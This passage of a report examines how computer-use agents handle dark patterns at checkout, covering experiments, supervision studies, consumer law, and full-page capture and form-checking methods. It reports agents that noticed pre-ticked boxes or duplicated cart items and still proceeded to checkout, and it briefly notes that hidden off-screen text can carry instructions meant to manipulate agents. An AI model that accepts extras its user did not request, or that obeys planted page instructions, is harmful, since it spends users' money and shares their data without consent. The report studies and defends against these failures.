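To tell whether an agent missed a dark pattern or noticed it and accepted it, researchers need some record of the agent's reasoning. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 small websites, each with one dark pattern, and tested six agents on them. Four were general models running in Browser Use (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the others were OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent. The researchers asked the four Browser Use agents to write down their reasons before each action. They counted an agent as aware of a pattern if it recognised the pattern or called the element deceptive in its reasoning.

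No agent recognised more than six of the 16 patterns, and most recognised three or four. All six agents still avoided patterns such as false urgency and shaming, usually because they had picked the first or easiest option for unrelated reasons. For instance, GPT-4o got past an emotional sales pitch by choosing the first reasonably priced item, and its reasoning didn't mention the pitch.

In the test closest to the headphones example, the site had already ticked a box consenting to share information. All four Browser Use agents left it ticked, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 had noticed it. In the reasoning the researchers quote, the box was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". The agent seems to have treated the tick as a step that somebody had already completed. An agent could respond the same way to an accessibility tree that lists the protection plan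 as "checked", so remedies that rely on page text may not solve the problem.

In another of the 16 tasks, the shop slipped an extra item into the cart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate but still went to checkout. Operator and Anthropic's agent avoided the extra item, and they stopped to ask the user when they reached the pre-checked box.

Cuvin and colleagues found similar reasoning in agents they had warned about dark patterns, including pre-checked boxes. One agent, buying a 3D printer, noted that express shipping was already selected and cost almost ten dollars, called it a bit pricey, and scrolled on to look for the checkout button. Another, buying a headset stand, saw an item called "Packaging" in the cart. It noted that the total of $928.20 was higher than expected, decided that this was normal for quality materials, and continued to checkout.

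Both of these agents had the extra on the screen and mentioned it, so a better view of the page wouldn't have helped. Other cases are harder to classify. Cuvin and colleagues label a case "ignoring" if the agent neither removed an unrequested donation nor mentioned it in its reasoning. The agent may have overlooked a donation in plain view, or the donation may have been off-screen. Their paper gives no count for each type of failure.

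Written reasoning also has limits as evidence. Tang and colleagues point out that it may be a justification made up afterwards. Operator's reasoning did come afterwards, because Operator doesn't normally show its reasons and the researchers had to ask for them at the end of each task. An agent can also take in a ticked box without mentioning it, so not mentioning the box is only weak evidence that the agent missed it.

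Warnings helped agents a little in Cuvin and colleagues' tests. Adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to the prompt lowered the average rate at which four agents fell for them from 74.7% to 62.7%. Most of the improvement was in conspicuous patterns, such as countdown timers and claims about popularity. The agents improved less on the other categories, including sneaking.

Telling the agent which type of pattern was present worked better, and the average fell to 46.1%. For sneaking, the warning told the agent to remove the added items or wait to buy until all the costs were clear. However, the researchers assumed that a perfect detector had identified the type. When four models did the detecting, they correctly spotted the pattern at some point in only 63% to 73% of tasks.

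In two test scenarios, one of which included the warranty, Ersoy and colleagues went further and gave agents an instruction that named the specific pattern and how to avoid it. The rate at which agents fell for the patterns dropped by 31.8% but was still 43.0%. A user who could write such an instruction would already know about the warranty and would hardly need the instruction.

### Where the box is on the page

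These experiments give rough estimates of noticing and accepting, but little information on how often the box was in the agent's view. Failing to reach content can also raise or lower an agent's score. An agent that never gets to the checkout can't buy the warranty, so it looks careful, while one that gets there but doesn't scroll to the box buys it. Guo and colleagues dropped the cases in which the visitor never met or never responded to the pattern, which were between 6.4% and 12.8% of each agent's tasks. That removes most of the first problem but not the second, because an agent that reached the right page, left the preselected plan selected and added the product to its cart would have counted as failing whether or not the plan had been in view.

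None of the four agent experiments compared the same ticked box at different heights on a page. Guo and colleagues kept the layout of each pattern largely constant because they recognised that placement might change what agents do. Tang and colleagues used one website per pattern. Cuvin and colleagues compared pages with and without a pattern but did not move the pattern. Ersoy and colleagues made eight versions of a subscription pop-up by changing its code, its appearance or both, but a pop-up opens on top of the page, so the agent doesn't have to scroll to it.

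The scrolling experiments in the previous section suggest that position would matter, but they used products and known targets, and an agent might treat a pre-checked box differently.

The cleanest test would put the same pre-ticked plan on the same payment page in three places: next to "Place order", a full screen above it, and a full screen below it. The task, agent and wording would stay the same, and the harness would save the scroll position, page text and agent's reasoning at every step. If the agent avoided the plan much less often when it was off-screen, its limited view of the page would be a large part of the problem. If avoidance was equally low in all three places, the agent would be either failing to notice the plan even when it was on-screen or noticing and accepting it. Guo and colleagues' browser extension could do most of this, since it can insert a pattern wherever the researchers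 choose.

Comparing agents that use screenshots with agents that use the accessibility tree is a poor substitute for testing the effect of off-screen content directly. When Cuvin and colleagues tested the open model GLM-4.5V, it fell for 45.0% of dark patterns with only the accessibility tree and 65.0% with a screenshot that had numbered labels. It completed slightly fewer tasks with the tree alone, 41.7% against 46.7%. The tree may have helped by listing boxes that were off-screen. But the researchers' explanation, that some dark patterns work through visual cues, is at least as likely, and the experiment can't separate the two.

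Ersoy and colleagues tested three agents with and without vision. With vision, Browser Use and WebArena's agent fell for more dark patterns, while DoBrowser, a browser extension, fell for fewer. Vision did not make any of the three more likely to both complete a task and avoid the pattern.

These four experiments tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a current agent.

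It is also hard to say whether newer models would have done better or worse. Cuvin and colleagues found that larger versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL fell for more patterns, from around 40% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell for more patterns when given a larger reasoning budget. In one task, with a small budget, the model dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as marketing. With a large budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated it as a possible sign that the product was worthwhile and bought that air fryer. For o3, more reasoning made almost no difference.

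Part of the trend with model size probably arises because weak agents fail before they can be fooled. Cuvin and colleagues also tested six small open models. The two that failed outright most often, in 65% and 70% of tasks, each fell for only 23.3% of patterns, while the two that failed least often, in 10% and 15% of tasks, each fell for 65.0%. Current models can complete most simple shopping tasks, so this effect has less room to grow. Further improvement could make them better at noticing extras, but newer tests are needed to show whether it has.

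### People supervising an agent

A person watching the agent might catch what it misses. Tang and colleagues tested this with 22 people in the second half of their study. Each participant did eight of the 16 tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a recording of it at work, next to a text panel with its plan. Participants could pause the video, approve the agent's actions by letting the video continue, or skip the task if they disagreed. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about dark patterns.

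The table shows the percentage of participants who avoided each of six patterns. Around 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a percentage by about nine points.

| Pattern | Alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item in the cart | 70.0% | 100% |
| Box already ticked | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded box | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
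| Information that the page disguises or plays down | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The paper's table shows that when participants were supervising, avoidance rose for ten dark patterns, fell for two, and stayed at 100% for the other four. The paper nevertheless reports that participants were less likely to fall for dark patterns in 14 of the 16 tasks when supervising.

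Operator may account for some of the rise from 33.3% to 80.0% for the ticked box. In the first half of the study, it had stopped at that box to ask the user, and participants almost always looked carefully when it asked for confirmation. It had also avoided the extra cart item without help. But a confirmation request doesn't guarantee a good decision. Operator also tended to ask before creating an account, yet only 25.0% of its supervisors avoided the unnecessary registration. People working alone often considered registration normal, and supervisors may have too.

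Supervisors' caution also protected them from patterns they hadn't identified, because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. But ending the task leaves it undone, and this caution works only for things the supervisor expects to see. Most people know that a purchase has terms, so they may notice that the agent has skipped them, but nobody watching the headphones purchase would think it odd that the agent hadn't scrolled down to a protection plan.

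Supervision made people less aware of what was on the page. Participants said they had not noticed a dark pattern 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunneling, in which people followed the agent's path and stopped looking at the rest of the page. Four participants said they had paid attention only to the item the agent selected, and so missed emotional appeals or scarcity claims attached to other products. Two looked only at the tab the agent had opened and missed the alternatives in other tabs. Another participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

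The way the agent presented its work added to the strain. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the video, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product but wasn't sure.

A supervisor who sees only the agent's view therefore can't see content that the agent never scrolls to. Tunneling also makes the supervisor less likely to notice content that does appear but lies off the agent's path. In the formula, the agent's d limits what the supervisor can catch, and tunneling lowers the supervisor's own n. A supervisor helps most when the agent has the box in view but doesn't notice it or leaves it ticked.

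Someone supervising a live session could take over and scroll the page, which the participants watching a recording couldn't do, but they would need a reason to, such as an unexpected order total. If the payment page in the headphones example shows the total next to "Place order", the supervisor would see $68.99 for a pair of $60 headphones, before tax and delivery. Many people would stop there, and Tang and colleagues found that 70% of people working alone noticed and corrected the extra item in their cart. A box that only covers consent to data sharing or acceptance of terms doesn't change the total, so the supervisor wouldn't have that clue.

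Tang and colleagues suggest that an agent asking for confirmation should show what it has inspected. Marks on the page could show which sections it had read, which options it had considered, and which pre-checked boxes it had flagged or passed over. A supervisor who saw that the agent had read only the top and bottom of the payment page would know to check the middle before approving the order.

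## Whether terms and extras accepted out of view bind the user

A month later, the shopper in the headphones example might notice the protection plan on a bank statement and ask for the $8.99 back. The shop could reply that the plan was on the payment page and that "Place order" covered everything there. Whether the shop is right depends partly on where the shopper lives, and partly on whether the dispute concerns contract terms, a paid extra or consent to the use of data. Courts considered the same argument in cases about human users long before computer-use agents existed.

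### Terms below the download button

The best-known American decision is *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp.* (2002), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Netscape offered a free browser add-on called SmartDownload on a page with a "Download" button at or near the bottom of the first screen. Visitors had to scroll to the next screen to see a sentence asking them to review and agree to a licence. The link in that sentence led to a list of licences, and a further link led to the text, which required private arbitration for nearly all disputes.

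Users later sued, alleging that SmartDownload secretly sent Netscape information about which files they were downloading. Netscape asked the court to send the case to arbitration. Four of the users had clicked "Download" on this page and said they had never seen any mention of a licence. A fifth said he got the program from another site, which gave even less notice.

The court applied California contract law, under which terms bind a consumer only if the page gives reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the consumer unambiguously shows agreement. Someone who hasn't seen the terms can still have "inquiry notice", meaning they knew enough that a prudent person would have looked further. Netscape argued that its visitors had inquiry notice because the terms were only one screen away and people could take as long as they liked to scroll.

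The court disagreed. Visitors may have known from the scroll bar that the page continued, but they had no reason to think that the rest contained a contract. One user had taken the scroll bar's position to mean that only formalities and standard links remained. The court saw no reason to assume that people scroll to further screens just because the screens are there. It also held that clicking "Download" wasn't agreement to a licence when visitors hadn't been told that it would be, so the users did not have to arbitrate.

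Nobody disputed that the same users had accepted the licence for Netscape's browser. The installer had shown them the licence text in a scrollable box and would not continue until they clicked "Yes". Courts have generally enforced terms presented this way, whether or not the customer read them. The notice that terms exist has to be in view, but the full text can be in a scrolling box or behind a link. So an agent that clicks "I agree" next to a small scrolling box has probably bound its user in the US, even if the screenshots show only a tenth of the text.

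In *Meyer v. Uber Technologies* (2017), the Second Circuit enforced Uber's terms because of where the notice of them appeared. Just below the registration button, Uber's sign-up screen stated that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms, and linked to them. Meyer said he hadn't noticed this, but the court held that a reasonable user would have, partly because the whole screen was visible without scrolling.

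A shop could argue that its case differs from *Specht*, where the court stressed that the software was free and that the page urged visitors to download it immediately. Someone paying $60 for headphones expects the purchase to have some terms. The argument is weaker for a protection plan than for a returns policy, because a buyer who expects terms doesn't necessarily expect a second product.

### What US regulators expect of sellers

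The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive business practices. Its staff guidance, *.com Disclosures* (2013), advises sellers to design advertisements so that customers don't have to scroll to find a necessary disclosure. If customers do have to scroll, the page should prompt them with a specific message such as "see below for important information on restocking fees". "Details below" is too vague, and a scroll bar isn't enough of a cue. A blank space or a row of links such as "contact us" can make people think the page has ended.

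The guide says that, ideally, customers should be unable to continue without scrolling through the disclosure. This would also help agents. If "Place order" stayed disabled until the visitor had scrolled past the protection plan, an agent that jumped straight to the button could not place the order, and scrolling back would probably put the plan in a screenshot.

The guide has no legal force and states that following it gives no safe harbor from liability. In 2022, FTC staff asked the public how to modernise it, saying that some companies were wrongly citing it to justify burying disclosures behind links. No revised version seems to have followed. The law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) still tells advertisers to check whether customers must scroll to a disclosure, and says the FTC now considers a disclosure effective only if it is "unavoidable". A shop that hides a fee risks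 an FTC case, but the case wouldn't by itself cancel the headphones buyer's order.

### Boxes the seller ticked

Consumers in the EU have a much simpler claim, because Article 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), the Consumer Rights Directive, requires the trader to get their express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If the trader inferred consent from a default option that the consumer had to reject, the consumer is entitled to a refund of that payment. A European Parliament notice on the directive gives pre-ticked boxes as an example.

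Under Article 22, an EU shopper could reclaim the cost of the plan even if the agent had seen the ticked box and left it ticked, as agents often did in the experiments.

The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to consent in *Planet49* (2019). Planet49 ran an online lottery with two checkboxes on its entry page. Entrants had to tick one, which let other companies send them advertising. The company had already ticked the other, which allowed cookies that tracked people's browsing, but entrants could untick it and still take part.

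The court ruled that the pre-ticked box didn't give valid consent. As the law firm HSF Kramer (2019) explained, consent requires active behaviour, and it would be "impossible" to tell objectively whether someone who left the tick in place had agreed or ignored the message. The court added that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, now requires "a clear affirmative action". If an agent never touched the box, its click log likewise can't show whether the agent accepted the term or overlooked it.

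These rules help the customer less when the box starts empty and the agent ticks it. The trader can then cite the tick as an affirmative action, and the dispute is over whether a program's click counts as the customer's own express consent.

### When software does the clicking

In the US, the starting point is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that nearly every state has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to electronic records without a person's review. The introduction to the Act states that such a program's actions bind the person using it, whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. A comment describes the program as a tool and adds that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

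The shop's checkout is an electronic agent too; the drafters give the example of an online bookseller that takes and confirms orders by machine. Section 14 lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or the resulting terms. The shopper therefore can't get out of the order just by saying that no human clicked.

But Section 14 also leaves the contract's terms to the ordinary law that governs it, and the drafters stressed that the Act is not a general contracting statute. A court that accepted the agent's click as the shopper's own would still have to decide whether the page gave reasonable notice of the plan.

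Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes in automated transactions, such as typing 10 for 1 in a quantity box. Several conditions could defeat the headphones buyer:

- The individual must have made the error while dealing with the other side's electronic agent. Here, the individual's own agent overlooked something. Still, if the law treats the agent as the buyer's tool when it makes a contract, it would be odd not to do so when it makes a mistake.
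- The shop's software must have given no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The shop would say that the buyer could have unticked the box or checked an order summary.
- On learning of the error, the buyer must promptly notify the shop and take reasonable steps to return what they received, and must not have benefited from it. The shop might argue that a plan in force for a month had already provided some value.

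If Section 10's special right doesn't apply, the buyer can still rely on the general law of mistake.

The drafters assumed that programs would act only within preset instructions. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and wrote that courts could then interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. They left open whether the user should bear more of the consequences in that case or less.

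### The EU's proposal on AI agents

In 2025, the legal scholar Christoph Busch argued that EU lawmakers should adapt consumer law to transactions that machines carry out and bring AI agents explicitly within the planned Digital Fairness Act, according to Tamim (2025) in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*.

The European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November 2026. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists AI agents acting on people's behalf among the subjects the proposal covers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would stop any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. An annex would list designs that are always unfair,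 and the Commission could add to the list.

The ban on deceptive design should cover a page that would fool a person as well as an agent. It applies less easily to a page that misleads only the software, because the consumer never sees the interface. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that whether the proposal can protect consumers well where AI agents are involved still needs to be examined. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Until then, an EU shopper with an unwanted plan can rely on Article 22.

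### Whose problem the agent's blind spot is

Where the EU's rules on pre-ticked boxes don't apply, the shop has a reasonable argument that the shopper is bound. The shopper chose to send software to the checkout and could have supervised it. The shop showed the agent the same page as everyone else and didn't know that the agent had looked at only part of it. If missing part of the page cancelled the deal, customers could avoid terms by using agents that look at less of it.

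Shops can sometimes tell that an agent is ordering, though. In the *FP-Agent* experiment, a website's own recordings of scrolling helped distinguish agents from people. A shop that detects software jumping straight to "Place order" and leaves the plan ticked anyway can hardly claim to be surprised that the customer didn't want it.

The shopper argues that the law can treat the click as theirs without treating them as having known about the plan. If the plan appeared only a full screen below the button, a person clicking the button wouldn't have had reasonable notice, and using an agent doesn't change that. Neither the shopper nor the agent saw the box. The shop put it there and ticked it, so the shop could have prevented the problem most easily.

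Legal notice depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed on the page, so the stronger argument probably varies from page to page. The shopper has the better case if the page would have hidden the plan from a human customer too. If the plan was right beside the button and only the agent missed it, an American court would probably side with the shop.

The question is harder when the agent also receives page text, because an accessibility tree may have listed the plan as "checked" even though no screenshot showed it. The law generally treats what a human representative knows as known to the person they represent, and the shop could ask a court to apply the same rule to the agent. But a tool doesn't know anything, so the shop would have to abandon the drafters' view of the agent as a tool. The shopper could then reply that a representative told to buy only the headphones had no authority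 to buy a plan. The shop would answer that it never heard about that instruction.

### What a viewport-only record can prove

Screenshots were evidence in *Specht* too. Four users attached images of the download page to their sworn statements. Three didn't show the reference to the licence, and the fourth showed only part of it, almost illegible, at the bottom. Under questioning, some users couldn't be sure that the images matched what they had seen. Netscape argued that the licence link appeared on the first screen on some computers, depending on the monitor and browser, and wanted a trial to decide what each user saw.

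The court refused to order a trial, partly because Netscape had earlier insisted that the judge could decide without one. It also cited the unusually full record, which included depositions, dozens of exhibits and a computer demonstration.

An agent's screenshots avoid some of these problems. The harness takes them during the session, so the page doesn't have to be reconstructed from memory, and if the viewport is fixed, its size shows how much of the page the agent saw at once. The shop could still object that the viewport was unusually small, since a notice just below the edge of a 768-pixel-high window might be visible without scrolling on an ordinary customer's monitor.

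A screenshot that shows a notice beside the button helps the shop, even though it comes from the customer's own record. One that shows the button without a notice helps the customer, but less than the images helped the users in *Specht*, who could click the download button on the first screen without passing the notice. An agent that jumps from the top of a page to the bottom may skip a notice that any human would have scrolled past. The screenshots prove what the agent saw, but the court also needs to know what was on the rest of the page, which the shop may be able to show from its own copy.

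In the EU, a screenshot showing the protection plan already ticked before the agent touched anything would be good evidence for a refund, because it shows that the seller set the default. In an American dispute, the shop could use the same screenshot to show that the plan was in plain view.

If no screenshot shows the box, the images can't show whether the shop or the agent ticked it. To prove that the shop did, the shopper would need a complete log of clicks and scripts in which nothing changes the box, and an order that includes the plan. The shop could also ask for any page text that the harness sent to the model.

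Gaps like these don't automatically favour the shop. In *Specht*, Netscape lost because it couldn't show that any of the users had entered into the agreement it was relying on. Under the GDPR, a company relying on someone's consent must be able to demonstrate it.

A developer who expects disputes should also keep the screenshots at their original size, because shrinking them could make a legible notice as hard to read as the one in the fourth user's image.

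## Capturing or reading the whole page before the agent submits

Just before the agent submits a payment page, the harness can take a full-page screenshot or read the page's structure as text. Either method can show the protection plan to the agent or a reviewer, who still has to notice it. The harness can also list the current value of every form field, compare the list with the user's instruction, and hold the order if something doesn't match.

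### Two ways to make a full-page screenshot

One way to capture the whole page is to have the browser draw more than the window shows. In Playwright, the option `full_page=True` does this, according to the *Screenshots* guide. In Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers, the `captureBeyondViewport` setting, which is off by default, lets a screenshot extend past the window. WebDriver BiDi, a newer standard for controlling browsers, offers a similar choice. MDN's *browsingContext.captureScreenshot command* lists "document", which covers the entire scrollable page, and "viewport", the default.

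The older WebDriver standard was less clear. A developer of WebKit, Safari's engine, read it as asking for the whole document but found that Chromium and Firefox captured only the visible area. By default, all of these current tools capture the viewport.

The other way is for the harness to scroll down the page, take a screenshot at each position, and stitch the images together. Chromium reports the heights of the page and the viewport, so the harness can choose positions that leave no gaps. The 4,500-pixel payment page from the headphones example needs five screenshots in a 900-pixel viewport.

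Stitching is slower, and the scrolling it requires can change some pages. A shop might open a pop-up when the visitor reaches the bottom, or enable an "I agree" button after the visitor scrolls through the terms. The harness should log these scrolls as its own, or a reviewer could conclude that the agent had read the whole page.

### What full-page images leave out

Krasun writes in *A complete guide on how to take full page screenshots* that the one-line setting for capturing a full page has so many caveats that developers may think the feature is broken.

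The most common problem is images that load late. Many sites tell the browser not to fetch an image until the visitor scrolls near it. According to web.dev's *Browser-level image lazy loading for the web*, Chrome fetches such an image once it is within 1,250 pixels of the viewport on a fast connection, or 2,500 pixels on a slow one. If the agent is at the top of the payment page on a fast connection, the browser won't have fetched any of these images more than 2,150 pixels down the page, and a full-page screenshot could show blank spaces there. A checkbox label is normally text, so it would still appear, but a price inside a picture might not. Embedded frames, which display one web page inside another, can load late in the same way, including those that hold ads.

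Scrolling through the page and waiting before the capture usually fixes this. Another option is to print the page to a PDF, because browsers load all images and frames at once for printing. Chromium can do this on command. But a site can have a separate print layout, so the PDF may not match what a visitor would have seen.

A feed that keeps growing has no final height, so a full-page image shows only what has loaded so far. Virtualized lists are harder to capture because they keep only the rows near the viewport in the DOM and remove the others as the visitor scrolls. A single full-page image therefore has empty space where the missing rows belong. Stitching together screenshots taken while scrolling works better for these lists, because each row is in the DOM when the harness captures it.

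Stitching works less well with elements that stay fixed in the window, such as a navigation bar or a "Place order" bar. Unless the harness hides the bar or crops it out, it appears in every piece of the image and covers part of the page each time. When the browser renders the whole page at once, the bar might appear only once, in a position that may not match where it was when the agent clicked. That could matter in a legal dispute, because American courts ask whether a notice was conspicuous to someone about to press the button. An ordinary viewport screenshot is better evidence of that.

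Full-page capture also fails when the content scrolls in a panel inside the page. *What Chrome DevTools full page capture can and cannot do*, a guide from a screenshot vendor, explains that Chrome's built-in command captures the document. In many web applications, the document is only as tall as the window and the content scrolls in an inner panel, so a "full-page" screenshot shows only one screen. Capturing the panel as a separate element in Playwright doesn't help, because the screenshot shows only the part currently scrolled into view.

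The harness can scroll each panel and stitch the screenshots together. It can also use a Playwright option that applies a temporary stylesheet during the capture, which could expand a 200-pixel box of terms to its full 2,000 pixels. The stylesheet can also hide elements, so anyone saving these images as evidence should save it with them.

Collapsed sections stay collapsed in every kind of screenshot, so the harness would have to click each line before it could capture fees like the click-to-reveal ones in *SusBench*.

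Very tall pages can also exceed what the browser can draw. *Screenshot of long Wikipedia page is missing lots of text* (jfkthame), a Firefox bug report, describes full-page images in which most text stopped about 16,384 pixels from the top. *Full Page Screenshot breaks after 16400px* (tusharamit) reports the same fault, which Mozilla marked as fixed in Firefox 111. Chromium has a similar limit when it draws graphics in software, according to *one solution for taking screen shot larger than 16384px with puppeteer* (matsuyama-k1), which avoids the limit by capturing the page in pieces. The vendor's guide says Chrome's own screenshot command cuts the image off without a warning.

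The limit applies to pixels in the image, and a high-density display uses two image pixels for each pixel of page height. Playwright's screenshots use the display's density by default, so a 9,000-pixel page on such a display produces an image 18,000 pixels tall, which is over the limit.

### How much of a long image the model can read

Models differ a good deal in the maximum image size they accept. At a width of 1,440 pixels, one viewport screenshot has 1.3 million pixels, the 4,500-pixel-tall payment page has 6.5 million, and a 14,400-pixel-tall page has 20.7 million.

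OpenAI divides an image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and charges 1.2 tokens for each on its recent models. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 30,000 squares at its "original" setting, the highest level of detail. At this width, that allows a page 21,312 pixels tall. The API rejects requests with taller images.

OpenAI's older models shrink long pages. OpenAI's computer-use guide for GPT-5.4 gives a limit of 10.24 million pixels, which would allow a page about 7,100 pixels tall. Under that limit alone, a page 14,400 pixels tall would shrink to 70% of its height and width, and 16-pixel text to about 11 pixels. But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also limit each side to 6,000 pixels, so the page shrinks to 42% and the text to less than 7 pixels.

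Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives image limits of 2,576 pixels per side and 4,784 tokens for Claude models with high-resolution vision, with one token per 28-by-28-pixel square. The table shows what happens to 16-pixel text and roughly how many tokens the image uses.

| Page height | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | Claude, high resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 pixels | 16 pixels, 1,570 tokens | 16 pixels, 1,570 tokens | 16 pixels, 1,720 tokens |
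| 4,500 pixels | 16 pixels, 7,610 tokens | 16 pixels, 7,610 tokens | 9 pixels, 2,760 tokens |
| 14,400 pixels | 16 pixels, 24,300 tokens | 7 pixels, 4,290 tokens | 3 pixels, 920 tokens |

The GPT figures are for the "original" setting. At "high", GPT-6 Astra would shrink the payment page to about 62% and its text to 10 pixels.

Claude's API usually shrinks large images automatically, but it rejects oversized images returned by the computer or browser tools, so the harness has to shrink them or cut them into tiles first. A tile 1,440 pixels wide can be up to 2,576 pixels tall without being shrunk, so the payment page fits into two tiles, which use about 8,400 tokens in total. The size limit for each image is stricter in requests with more than 20 images. An older version of Anthropic's documentation puts that limit at 2,000 pixels a side, which would mean three tiles.

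Five ordinary viewport screenshots would use about 8,600 Claude tokens, almost the same as one full-page capture. Compared with scrolling through the page, a full-page capture saves steps but few tokens, and it doesn't depend on where the agent chooses to scroll. A session with 60 viewport screenshots contains about 103,000 image tokens, so one full-page capture before a purchase would add about 8%.

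Agents shouldn't use a full-page image to choose where to click. In Anthropic's browser tool, click coordinates refer to the viewport, and the model infers the viewport's size from the screenshots it receives, so Anthropic advises keeping all screenshots the same size. If a harness passed a full-page image back as an ordinary screenshot, the model might try to click the protection plan at a height of 2,400 pixels in a window only 900 pixels tall. Playwright's *Screenshots* page for its agent tools likewise describes screenshots as for looking at the page and the accessibility tree as for choosing what to click.

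A full-page image saved for a reviewer doesn't have to meet the model's limits. Playwright's agent tool can save one to disk and, with one setting, leave it out of the reply to the model. This uses no tokens, but it doesn't help the agent. A reviewer who sees the protection plan in the saved image may also wrongly assume the agent saw it, so the record also needs the viewport screenshots and scroll positions.

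### Reading the page's structure

Reading the page as text is often a better way to find off-screen content, provided the harness requests it. Anthropic's `read_page` action leaves out off-screen elements by default but includes them if the model sets `filter` to "all". Setting it to "interactive" returns only the visible elements that a visitor can operate, such as links, buttons and checkboxes.

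An agent looking for a checkbox might choose "interactive", which would leave out the protection plan on the payment page. "All" would include it, but by default the action reads only 15 levels down the tree. Shops often nest page elements deeply, so a checkbox at level 18 wouldn't appear. The output should also stop at 50,000 characters, with a notice that it was cut off. Claude can then ask for one part of the page at a time.

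In Anthropic's example output, each element takes up about 27 characters, so the 50,000-character cap allows roughly 1,800 elements. Few checkout pages have that many, although a single country menu can add more than 200. At the usual rough estimate of four characters per token, a reading that reaches the cap uses around 12,500 tokens, about as many as seven viewport screenshots. A page with 200 elements would use fewer tokens than one screenshot.

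Other ways of reading a page leave out more. Anthropic's `get_page_text` returns the visible text and prioritizes the main article, so it works better on a news story than on a checkout page. OpenClaw's *Browser agent tools*, the documentation for another agent program, describes a similar action that reads only the first "article", "main" or "body" section it finds, up to 40,000 characters. If a shop puts its order summary in a sidebar outside the main section, the agent won't get it. Plain text also doesn't show whether a box is ticked.

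OpenClaw can also search a page's structure for particular words, but only within the returned snapshot. If that snapshot is incomplete, a search for "protection plan" could find nothing even if the phrase is on the page.

Some content isn't in the structure to begin with. Anthropic says the tree often has no useful entry for canvas drawings (graphics that a script paints pixel by pixel), embedded video, remote desktops, long virtualized lists and frames from other websites. Text inside a picture is also missing unless the site's developers described it in the page's code. Frames from other sites matter most at a checkout, because payment companies use them for card fields, and an insurer could use one for its offer. The agent needs a screenshot to see any of this content.

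A list of a page's elements also loses visual relationships. In *SusBench*, for example, a fake Starbucks button lost its "Advertisement" label. A list could similarly include a "Continue" button without showing that it sat under an insurer's logo.

*SusBench* also comes close to a direct comparison, because Guo and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 in both Anthropic's screenshot-only agent and Browser Use. The table shows how often each agent avoided the dark pattern.

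| Pattern | Screenshots only | Screenshots and page elements |
|---|---|---|
| Preselection | 18.8% | 33.3% |
| Hidden information | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Pop-up ad | 65.5% | 93.1% |
| Disguised ad | 83.9% | 46.7% |
| All nine patterns | 62.4% | 66.0% |

The list of page elements may have helped the agent with preselected options and pop-ups, and hurt it with disguised ads. But these differences are as uncertain as the others in that study, and the two harnesses also had different prompts and actions. Even with the list, the agent kept the preselected option two times out of three.

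Giving the model more text also carries a security risk. A page can contain instructions written to manipulate an agent, and off-screen text is a good place to hide them from the user. Anthropic treats all page content as untrusted and automatically scans what the browser returns for such instructions. A harness that reads the whole page at every step gives an attacker more opportunities to manipulate the agent than one that reads it once before making a payment.

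### Checking the form before the agent submits it

The harness can do part of this work without relying on the model. Before a submitting action, ordinary code can list what the browser is about to send and look for anything that neither the user nor the agent chose. The check goes through these steps:

1. **Hold the action.** When the agent tries to press a button that pays, sends a form or accepts terms, the harness doesn't press it yet.
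2. **List every control,** wherever it is on the page, including those in inner scrolling boxes and hidden ones. For each, record the label, the current value, the value when the page loaded, and whether the agent changed it.
3. **List every price line** and the total.
4. **Compare each entry with the instruction.** An entry is either something the user requested, something the order can't go through without, or neither.
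5. **Stop and ask** about anything in the last group, giving its name and price.
6. **Apply the answer and read the page again,** because removing one item can change the total or bring up another offer. Repeat until nothing is left to ask.
7. **Save the list, then release the action.**

Suppose the user has asked for one pair of $60 headphones. The agent has filled in the card details at the top of the payment page and found a reference to "Place order" near the bottom. It tries to click the button without scrolling. The harness holds the click and produces this list:

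| Position | Control or price line | When the page loaded | Now | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pixels | Card details | Empty | Filled in by the agent | Needed |
| 1,300 pixels | Standard delivery | Selected | Selected | Needed |
| 2,400 pixels | Two-year protection plan, $8.99 | Ticked | Ticked | Not requested |
| 2,900 pixels | Marketing emails | Ticked | Ticked | Not requested |
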